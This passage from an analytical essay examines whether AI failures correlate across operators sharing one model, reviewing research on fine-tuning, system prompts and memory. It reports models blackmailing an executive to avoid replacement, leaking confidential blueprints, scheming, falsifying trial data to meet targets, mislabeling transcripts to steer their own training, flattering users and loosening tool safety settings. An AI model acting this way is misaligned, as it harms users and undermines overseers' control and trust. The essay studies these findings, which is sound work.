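But a model may keep the harmful tendency even after its answers recover. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the subspace, then added the harmful direction again. Misalignment returned at the same strength α as before the edit, and about 97 percent of the structure had re-formed inside the subspace the edit targeted.

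### Which data, and which questions?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that all such fine-tunes activate one evil persona. They compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. In an OLMo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, close to what Nadaf found. But the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, or practically none. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model more misaligned.

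The format of the data explains part of this. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and statements of unpopular taste as computer functions that returned the same content, and they rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. All three of Nadaf's adapters came from datasets of advice, so their common format may partly explain their similarity of 0.90. A bank and a tutoring company that both train on questions and answers might push the model in the same direction, while a software company that trains on code might push it in another.

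Li and colleagues also found that the harm varied by question. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each was from its average activity on the training prompts. Fine-tuning made answers more harmful on questions closer to that average, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model in its prompt to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a new character that answers every question badly.

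Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a related result without measuring distance to the training data. They recorded a model's activity on each test question before fine-tuning, reduced it to 150 numbers, and used those to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. These predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. So the weights that all operators start from partly determine which questions will get harmful answers, before anyone chooses the training data.

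Each operator's data may explain some of the remaining variation. Zhang and colleagues point out that scores on the same question differed more between narrow datasets than they would have if the original model determined everything. In one comparison, they trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted, but even the most upvoted caused some. Their prediction experiments covered only two Qwen models, both fine-tuned with LoRA.

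### One tendency, many private triggers

An operator's private data can trigger a tendency already in the shared weights. If the bank trains on bad investment advice and the tutoring company trains on wrong mathematics, their datasets share no examples, but both products could start giving malicious answers through the same internal features. The products may still fail at different times, or only one may fail, because each failure depends on that company's own bad data.

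Suppose a thousand operators fine-tune one model, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of using data bad enough to trigger the tendency. Suppose also that nobody knows whether this model has the tendency, and that the odds are even. Each operator's chance of failure is then 1 percent. In the notation used earlier, *q* is 0.02 if the model has the tendency and 0 if it doesn't, so

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.0001}{0.0099} \approx 0.01$$

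Failures at any two operators look almost independent. If the bank's fine-tune is misaligned, the chance that the tutor is misaligned too rises only from 1 to 2 percent. But across all thousand products, either about 20 fail or none do, and the effective number of independent deployments is about 90.

Failures would be much more correlated if their triggers had a common source. Operators may buy training examples from the same supplier or generate them with the same model, so one bad batch could reach hundreds of fine-tunes. Those products would then fail together even if each operator kept its final dataset secret.

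If two products both became misaligned, they would probably go wrong on some of the same questions, since both start from the same internal representation of those questions. The distance effect that Li and colleagues found would reduce this overlap by concentrating the bank's worst answers near finance and the tutor's near schoolwork. Some misaligned models behave badly only when a particular word or context appears, so an auditor who sent both products the same prompts might find the fault in one and miss it in the other.

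## How much does an operator's system prompt change?

Many operators never fine-tune the model. The bank could build its agent by writing a page of instructions that give the model a name, a tone, a list of tasks and some rules. The tutoring company could do the same with identical weights. If prompts like these made the two products fail independently, operators would get protection against shared failures with almost no extra work.

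A system prompt can change the style of a model's answers, how often the model does harm, and which inputs make it fail. An auditor might send the same 100 test prompts many times to two products that run the same model with different system prompts. If each product fails half the time on the same 20 prompts and never on the other 80, each fails on 10 percent of attempts. Both fail on 5 percent, five times the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent.

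If the tutoring company rewrites its system prompt in a friendlier tone, those figures stay the same. If it adds a safety rule that halves the tutor's failure rate on each of the 20 prompts, joint failures fall to 2.5 percent, which is still five times the new chance level of 0.5 percent. Joint failures would fall to the chance level only if the new system prompt changed which prompts the tutor fails on. If its failures moved to 20 prompts picked at random, the two products would fail together on about 1 percent of attempts, as independence predicts, even with the tutor's original failure rate.

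### Nine words or 261

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. Each agent ran about 400 sessions. The text files that controlled its behavior included a personality file, which became part of the system prompt. The researchers changed the personality file for four agents, the underlying model for four and the operating rules for four, and left one on the default settings as a control.

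All four personalities ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but posts and comments averaged 9 words for "Oracle", which was told to speak rarely, and 261 for "Explainer". Average length varied less across the five models, including the control's (92 to 216 words), and across the four sets of operating rules (66 to 93 words). An argumentative personality used phrases such as "however" and "I disagree" about 33 times per 100 sentences, three times as often as the control.

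The study had only one agent per condition, so we can't separate the effect of a personality from chance events in one week's conversations. The researchers also chose the four personalities to be as distinct as possible, so the range of 9 to 261 words partly reflects that choice. Real operators' prompts may differ much less. The length of a post and the number of times it contains "but" also don't measure whether it is wrong or harmful.

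A more tightly controlled experiment found that prompts and models had similar effects on one aspect of style. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. Their analysis treats each answer's score as a sum:

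$$Y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} + (\alpha\beta)_{\text{model, prompt}} + \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the overall average, α and β are the effects of the model and the prompt, αβ is any extra effect of combining that model with that prompt, and ε is the variation between repeated answers. For originality, the model explained 41 percent of the variance, the prompt 36 percent, and the extra effect of combining them 12 percent. The remaining 11 percent was variation between repeated answers. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51 percent and the prompt only 4 percent.

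This difference probably arose because several of the prompts pushed for original ideas but none asked for a larger number of ideas. Wording mattered little unless it changed what the prompt asked for. Originality rose when a prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, but synonyms, spelling mistakes and a different order of information had no significant effect. If this applies to system prompts, two operators who give the same instruction in different words get almost no variety from the different wording. But the experiment covered only one task, and the researchers put their instructions in the request itself, without a system prompt.

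### Does a prompt change which questions a model gets wrong?

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, studied actual system prompts. They had a small Qwen model write 16 of them, then answer the same questions 128 times under each. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*ₙ under prompt *n*, the real variation among *N* prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

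where p̄ is the average over the prompts. On tests of following exact instructions, this variation was much larger than the noise from random sampling. On competition mathematics, it was smaller than the noise.

As Gao and colleagues averaged over more mathematics questions, the prompts' scores became more similar, because a prompt that helped with one question could hurt with another. Two prompts with equal average scores can therefore tend to fail on different questions. Suppose a model solves question A 70 percent of the time and question B 30 percent of the time with one prompt, and the reverse with another. Averaged across the two questions, two deployments that both use the first prompt would fail together on 29 percent of attempts. If each used a different prompt, they would fail together on 21 percent, less than the 25 percent expected if their failures were independent.

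So system prompts can, in principle, make failures less correlated without making either product more accurate. But Gao and colleagues didn't count joint failures. On mathematics, the differences between prompts were small compared with random variation, so the real benefit there is probably much smaller than in this example.

### Five programs and a vote

Nogueira and colleagues counted joint failures. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at each combination, this gave 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41 percent that failed three basic tests, since nobody would use such programs in a backup system, and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

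About two-thirds of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. The average Z score, which measures the excess, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Pairs from the same model averaged 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Using the same kind of prompt made a difference of only 0.03.

The researchers then simulated systems in which several programs vote on each answer. If *R* is the chance of passing every test for a problem, the share of the possible benefit that voting achieves is

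$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

where *R*_independent is what the vote would achieve if the same programs failed independently. Over all sets of five programs, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have allowed.

| What the five programs might share | Effectiveness if they all share it | Effectiveness if they don't |
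|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

This experiment answers the question about prompts better than the last row suggests. Five programs that shared a kind of prompt could still come from different models, so the rise from 0.42 to 0.44 mostly reflects what varied prompts add when the models already vary. The bank and the tutor use one model, so the figure of 0.24 is closer to their case. Most sets of five programs from one model probably included more than one kind of prompt, since only one random set in 81 would have used a single kind if the three kinds were equally common. Voting among programs from one model therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible benefit even with varied prompts.

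Like the Z score, *R*_independent is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so even programs with no shared faults would usually score below 1 in every row. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they used totals, such as the size of a grid, but not the arrangement of the values in it.

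This result may not apply to the bank and the tutor, mainly because the experiment's prompts were nothing like an operator's. They suggested ways to approach a coding problem, while a system prompt gives a model a role, goals and permissions, and may put some subjects off limits. A bank's agent that discusses only accounts won't fail on a chemistry question that a tutor would try to answer. The experiment is good evidence that asking one model to think differently does little to vary its mistakes, but weak evidence about the effect of giving it different jobs. It provides no evidence about whether a model will knowingly do harm.

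### One model with eight goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 for harmful conduct while varying the goal in its system prompt. The model handled email for a fictional military contractor, and the emails revealed that the company was moving in the opposite direction from the model's goal. Then someone claiming to represent a competitor that shared the model's goal asked for confidential blueprints. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each of eight goals.

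| Goal in the system prompt | Runs in which the model leaked the blueprints |
|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | 84% |
| Global sharing of benefits | 60% |
| American interests | 57% |
| Safe and responsible AI | 26% |
| Rapid deployment of AI | 20% |
| Collective welfare | 18% |
| Practical results | 9% |
| Ethical principles first | 2% |

All 800 runs used the same weights, so what an operator writes can affect whether a model fails rarely or usually. Some of the difference may come from the company's emails rather than the system prompt, because the emails had to change for the company to oppose each goal. The cautious-sounding goal of "safe and responsible AI" led to more leaks than "rapid deployment", so the results are also hard to predict from the wording.

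Directly forbidding the harm reduced it but did not stop it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of runs when its goal conflicted with the company's and it faced replacement by another model. After Anthropic added rules against using personal affairs as leverage and against disclosing confidential information, the blackmail rate fell to 37 percent. In the leaking scenario, the same rules reduced the rate from 96 to 75 percent.

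The effect of removing the assigned goal varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs when it faced replacement but had no assigned goal and no conflict with the company. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to zero. Two operators using different models could make the same edit and come away with opposite impressions of how much it matters.

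Anthropic designed these scenarios so that harm looked like the only way to protect the goal, and revised them until its own models misbehaved. When it removed both the conflict and the threat, 16 models produced no blackmail and a single leak. A dangerous goal therefore had little effect until a situation set the model against the company. Deployments with different goals might misbehave at very different rates in such situations but all behave well otherwise, so their failures would cluster on the same occasions.

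*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios to test whether long-term goals make agents scheme, meaning they covertly pursue aims that conflict with their assigned task. With no long-term goal, pressure or hints in the instructions, a judge model marked 22 to 32 percent of runs as scheming. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81 percent in the four models with reported figures. Adding only pressure, such as a warning that failure would end the agent's contract, raised it by 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

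The effect of a goal is large, but these rates probably exaggerate the danger. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. Some of the goals were also themselves harmful. One prompt told an agent to gain lasting access to a bank's systems and make the bank dependent on it, so an agent that did this was partly obeying its operator. Compared with human labels, the judge had a recall of 100 percent and an accuracy and precision of 83.03 percent each, which is possible only if it marked every run in the sample as scheming. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize a run without scheming, and many of the runs counted in the 22 to 32 percent may be false alarms.

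### How much the weights limit the prompt

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under more ordinary business pressure. In each of 40 scenarios, the system prompt gave the agent a role and rules, and the user's message set a target that the agent couldn't honestly reach. One agent had to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but found only 30, so it overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others to make them qualify.

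The researchers wrote each user message in two versions, one demanding the result and one only stressing how much depended on it. Switching versions changed a model's rate of serious violations by about 7 percentage points on average, but not always in the same direction. The demand raised Grok-4.20's rate from 56.4 to 69.2 percent and lowered GPT-5.5's from 25.0 to 17.5 percent, though the difference for GPT-5.5 was only three runs. The models differed from each other far more, with overall rates ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok-4.20.

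This experiment varied the user's message but not the system prompt, which contained ethical or legal rules in every run. Most of the models still broke those rules at least a quarter of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will follow privacy law just because the system prompt tells it to.

*From 8B to Frontier* (2026) extended Anthropic's blackmail test to 22 models from nine developers, with up to five versions of the system prompt for each model and 100 runs per version. The table compares the usual prompt with one that adds an instruction not to jeopardize human safety.

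| Model | Blackmail rate with the usual prompt | Rate with the safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Permissive instructions could have the opposite effect. Ministral 8B, a small model, went from 18 to 68 percent when the prompt said that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stayed at zero with that instruction, and also when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. How much an operator's prompt matters therefore depends on the model's weights, which the operator didn't choose in any detail and usually can't change.

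The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that a prompt can also change which situations cause a model to fail, as well as how often it fails. The safety instruction reduced the model's blackmail rate by only about a third, but it reduced leaks of confidential documents from 54 to 12 percent and the rate at which the model let an executive die from 91 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. If one operator included the instruction and another didn't, both products would be prone to blackmail, but the second would be much more prone to the other two harms. However, three contrived situations are too few to establish a pattern.

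The zeros may be too reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, often recognized the scenario as a test and said so in its answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that blackmail by an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. The paper also describes a task in which one sentence in the prompt greatly changed the behavior of recent Claude models.

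The models had to judge 18 transcripts in which an AI system had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", whether or not the refusal was right. When the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to behave that way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. It gave the wrong label in 27.8 percent of attempts without the warning, and in 16.7 percent when the prompt said that transcripts labeled "compliant" would be used for this training instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent when the prompt said that "compliant" rather than "non-compliant" transcripts would be used.

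With the original warning, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 percent. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand, so they caution against ranking the companies by these figures. Comparisons within each Claude model are more reliable because only the stated consequence changed.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. But 75.6 percent of its answers then contained no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one. This is still a failure for an operator who needs the labels, although a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong label. Two operators using the same model with different definitions could think their problems were unrelated, when both came from the model's objection to how someone would use its answer.

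### What a thousand different prompts would buy

Operators can reliably use system prompts to vary a model's style. Prompts can also vary how often a model does harm, if the model responds to such instructions. The evidence that prompts change which inputs cause failure is much weaker. It comes from mathematics questions on one small model and from three staged crimes, and prompts had almost no effect in the programming experiment.

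Even where prompts change the rate of harm, it may be better for all operators to use the same good prompt than for their prompts to vary. Suppose a thousand operators build products on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each product meets the blackmail scenario once. If no operator includes the safety instruction, about 950 products will attempt blackmail. If half include it, about 525 will, and if all include it, only about 100 will. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding numbers would be about 990, 920 and 850. On Claude Opus 4.7, going by the same tests, no products would attempt blackmail, with or without the instruction.

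## Does personalization make each user's assistant fail differently?

An operator's system prompt is the same for all users, so it doesn't make one user's assistant fail differently from another's. Personalization might, because it adds text that differs from person to person. If the tutoring company starts keeping notes on its pupils, one pupil's notes might mention exam nerves and another's a part-time job in a kitchen, and the tutor would then explain fractions differently to each. With millions of users, almost every answer could have a different input, even though the same weights produce them all.

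### How an assistant remembers

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the usual steps. Software extracts statements about the user from past conversations *D* and stores them in a memory bank *M*. When the user makes a new request *q*, the software retrieves related memories *R*, and the model *G* writes an answer *y* from the request and the memories together:

$$M = \text{Extract}(D), \qquad R = \text{Retrieve}(q, M), \qquad y = G(q, R)$$

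Retrieval usually works by similarity, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*. The software turns the request and each memory into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the memories by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert v_m \rVert}$$

It then copies the highest-ranked memories into the prompt. A memory can score well and still be inappropriate to include. For example, a note about someone's illness may share many words with an email to their employer.

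Consumer chatbots often don't search for relevant memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites extracted system prompts which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT can use details that a user has asked it to keep and information from past chats, according to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3 percent of the time in 2026, up from 55.3 percent in 2025.

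OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, so a bad memory can outlast the conversation that produced it. Users can also choose a ready-made personality, such as ChatGPT's "Nerdy" one, but everyone who picks the same personality gets the same instructions.

None of this changes the weights. In the notation used earlier, memory varies only *x*, while a separate adapter for each user would vary ΔΦ. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailored to you* that fine-tuning on a user's data could produce quite different behavior from putting the same information in a prompt. The experiments below all used prompts, so they provide little evidence about personal adapters.

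A personal agent that misuses a memory can take a wrong action. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a Dot learns how its user likes things done and looks for ways to help before anyone asks. Dots can now sign in to websites (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and ChatGPT can complete purchases for US subscribers once they approve. If such an agent remembered that its user hated interruptions, that memory might affect how often it asked for approval.

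### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested whether true and harmless memories make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Their test, PS-Bench, gives ten personas long histories of everyday conversation. Five memory systems stored those histories and retrieved three memories for each request. A comparison version used the same prompt template without memories. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, averaged over eight categories, for three of the five systems.

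| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 27.1% | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 20.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 26.2% |

Harmful answers became more common in 185 of the 200 combinations of model, memory system and category. Eleven of the 15 exceptions concerned privacy. Guo and colleagues think that a memory can make a dangerous request seem innocent. In their example, an agent that remembered a user's hiking trips treated such a request as a question about campfires and answered it in detail. Measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. Adding memories moved the model's internal activity on harmful requests closer to its activity on harmless ones.

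Mem0 stores fairly abstract memories, while A-Mem and MemOS keep detailed episodes. A-Mem and MemOS did more damage than Mem0 in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. The exception was A-Mem with GPT-4o. The systems also organize and search their memories differently, so detail may not be the only reason.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 16 to 244 percent, the largest being a rise from 9.0 to 30.9 percent. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used a different test and found that simple forms of memory raised harmful compliance only from 9.8 percent to between 11.6 and 13.5 percent. Newer models are also affected. When Zhang and colleagues planted innocent-looking memories to support a later harmful request, the rate of harmful answers rose from zero to at least 11 percent for GPT-5.1 and at least 17 percent for Claude Sonnet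 4.6.

A user's past conversations affect which harmful requests the assistant answers. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about one theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some personas' histories. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the category related to that theme and stayed level or fell in the others. The assistant might therefore give harmful answers about fraud to a pupil who often talks about being short of money, and about self-harm to one who often talks about feeling low.

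The rates also differed between personas. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests to suit each persona, the rate rose most for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It rose only slightly for Evan, who mostly discussed daily routines.

### Leaks, agreement and skipped safeguards

Memories can also spoil answers to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues looked for three such failures. In leakage, a memory influences an unrelated task. In sycophancy, the agent tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In the third, the agent changes a software tool's safety settings, such as its validation, logging, rollback and approval steps, because of something personal like a user's impatience. The table shows how often each failure occurred in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer.

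| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy without memory | Sycophancy with memory | Tool failures without memory | Tool failures with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5% | 30.5% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 18.0% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0% | 25.0% | 33.5% | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.5% | 20.0% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 82.9% |
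| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% | 22.9% | 77.1% |

Memory made both sycophancy and tool failures more common in all six models. But even without memories, the models chose poor tool settings in 39 percent of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives that average as 5.1 percent, which contradicts its detailed results and makes the effect of memory look larger than it was.

The choice of model affected leakage far more than the choice of memory software. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests with Mem0, A-Mem and MemOS, and each model's leakage rates on these three systems and OpenClaw were within 10 percentage points of each other. Across models, leakage on OpenClaw ranged from 2 to 79.5 percent. The tendency to misapply a memory therefore seems to come largely from the weights, which all users of a model share.

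The cases for leakage and sycophancy came from PersistBench, where results for 18 models were even worse. The median model failed 53 percent of the leakage cases and 97.8 percent of the sycophancy cases. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 4 percent and 59 percent, respectively. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. Under that rule, a model with an independent 50 percent chance of giving a bad answer each time would fail 87.5 percent of cases.

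Memories can even change answers to factual questions. Xiang and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a user's mistaken belief, such as a memory of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and then asked a neutral question. All three models they tested became less accurate, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest drop, from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. Some agents may also store a user's mistaken claims in their lasting memory, profile or skills, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a test for this.

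### Thirty-eight students and ten dilemmas

Most of these experiments used invented users, but for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 US students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

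Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile based on that history. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
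| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarized. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the student. Other results are consistent with this. Machine-written conversations with nothing about any student in them raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference, nor did how well a model understood their personality, which the researchers checked for two models. With only 38 students, though, the study could have missed moderate differences.

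If the instruction is the main cause, personalization can make many users' assistants worse in the same way at the same time. Suppose two students ask Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same dilemma. If their answers were independent, both would be sycophantic about 9 percent of the time without context and about 56 percent of the time with a profile for each student, however different the profiles were.

### What five days of use changed

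A trial at Google DeepMind gives a reason to doubt that memory causes every effect on users of a personalized assistant. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a control group's received no information about its user. The researchers measured effects as Cohen's *d*, a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

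As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot (by 0.19 per session) and rated it as more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12). Personalization made no significant difference to these trends, although people did notice it. They rated the personalized chatbots as much more personal, by 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the survey. Personalization also didn't lead people to accept significantly more impossible suggestions from the chatbot.

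After the first session, however, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 with memory and 0.41 with the survey. The memory group's chatbot had nothing stored in memory on the first day, so it differed from the control only in its instructions to personalize. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the result. As in the study of students, an instruction that was the same for everyone may have mattered more than any information the model had about a particular person.

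The trial measured how people responded, not how often the chatbot gave bad advice, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on sycophancy and harmful requests. But it shows why a study of personalization needs a control group that uses an ordinary chatbot for just as long. Without one, researchers could mistake the effects of repeated use for effects of memory.

### One tendency, different mistakes

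These findings suggest that a user's memories affect which requests the assistant gets wrong, while the model and the provider's software affect how readily it misapplies any memory. Pulipaka and colleagues came close to testing the effect of memories directly. When they randomly swapped memories between test cases, so that each request came with memories meant for another, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. A request that is risky for one user can therefore be fairly safe for another.

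Suppose two pupils send the tutor the same 100 requests. Ten match something in the first pupil's notes, and ten others match something in the second's. The tutor has a 40 percent chance of misusing a pupil's notes on a request that matches them and a 4 percent chance on any other. Each pupil then gets a bad answer 7.6 percent of the time. Both get a bad answer to the same request 0.45 percent of the time, slightly less than the 0.58 percent expected if their failures were independent. If both pupils' notes had matched the same ten requests, both would get a bad answer 1.74 percent of the time. Different memories can thus keep two users' failures from overlapping more than they would by chance.

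But a provider's change to the model could make both pupils' assistants worse on the same day, even if their notes had nothing in common. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, was such a change.

Settings in the memory software can have a similar reach. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories above a minimum similarity to the request. Raising that minimum from 0 to 60 percent reduced leakage from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but models then failed to use helpful memories in 97 percent of cases, up from 20 percent. If a provider applied the same minimum to every user, changing it could fix or cause such failures in millions of assistants at once.

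The example of the two pupils unrealistically assumes that they send the same requests. People mostly ask about their own lives, so their requests match their memories more often than they would by chance. This probably makes each person's assistant fail more often, while keeping the failures on different subjects.

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly such failures correlate across real users. PS-Bench reports average rates for invented personas. PersistBench kept cases that made several models fail, so it can't show how often failures coincide in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues' data come closest, since each model answered the same ten dilemmas with 38 real people's profiles. Anyone with those answers could count how often two students' assistants failed on the same dilemma, and use the answers the models gave without context to allow for dilemmas that are hard for everyone. Ten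 dilemmas would give only a rough estimate. A provider could get a better estimate from its own records by sampling conversations from many users each day and checking whether the users' failure rates rise and fall together when it changes the model or the memory software.

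## Can failures share a cause and still look different?

Suppose the bank offers 1,000 customers a personalized investment adviser, and on the same morning they all ask it about the same stock. The evidence favors neither buying nor selling, so a sound adviser would tell everyone to hold. But this model tends to agree with its users. Their stored profiles show that 500 lean toward buying and 500 toward selling, and the adviser endorses each customer's leaning. If they all trade the same amount, the purchases and sales cancel out. Anyone who watched only the net orders would not notice that the same tendency had misled all 1,000 customers.

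The tendency to agree is the failure mechanism, and the advice to buy or sell is the output. Let *L*ᵢ be +1 if customer *i* leans toward buying and −1 if the customer leans toward selling. Let *m* be 1 on days when the model has the tendency, perhaps because of a faulty update, and 0 on other days. The advice is then

$$A_i = mL_i$$

where +1 means buy, −1 means sell and 0 means hold. If the customers' leanings are independent and average μ, the covariance between the advice to any two customers is

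$$\text{Cov}(A_i, A_j) = \text{Var}(m)\,\mu^2$$

When leanings split evenly, μ is zero and the advice to one customer is uncorrelated with the advice to another. But any advice other than "hold" is wrong, and every customer gets such advice on the same days, so the failures have a correlation of 1.

Whether purchases and sales cancel out depends on the customers, not the model. If a newspaper story had made 700 of them lean toward buying, the same tendency would have produced 400 more purchases than sales.

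Some evidence suggests that models bend financial answers toward a user's views. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models financial questions with known answers, then added invented details about a user whose beliefs and past behavior conflicted with the right answer. On one of the two tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87 to 49 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83 to 24 percent. Depending on the model, 52 to 85 percent of the wrong answers included no mention of the influence of the user's preferences, so a customer would often have no warning.

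We can infer little about ordinary customers from the size of those drops, because the researchers, who work for the AI vendor Writer, designed every profile to conflict with the correct answer. They also didn't test advice on whether to buy or sell.

### Same cause or same kind of failure?

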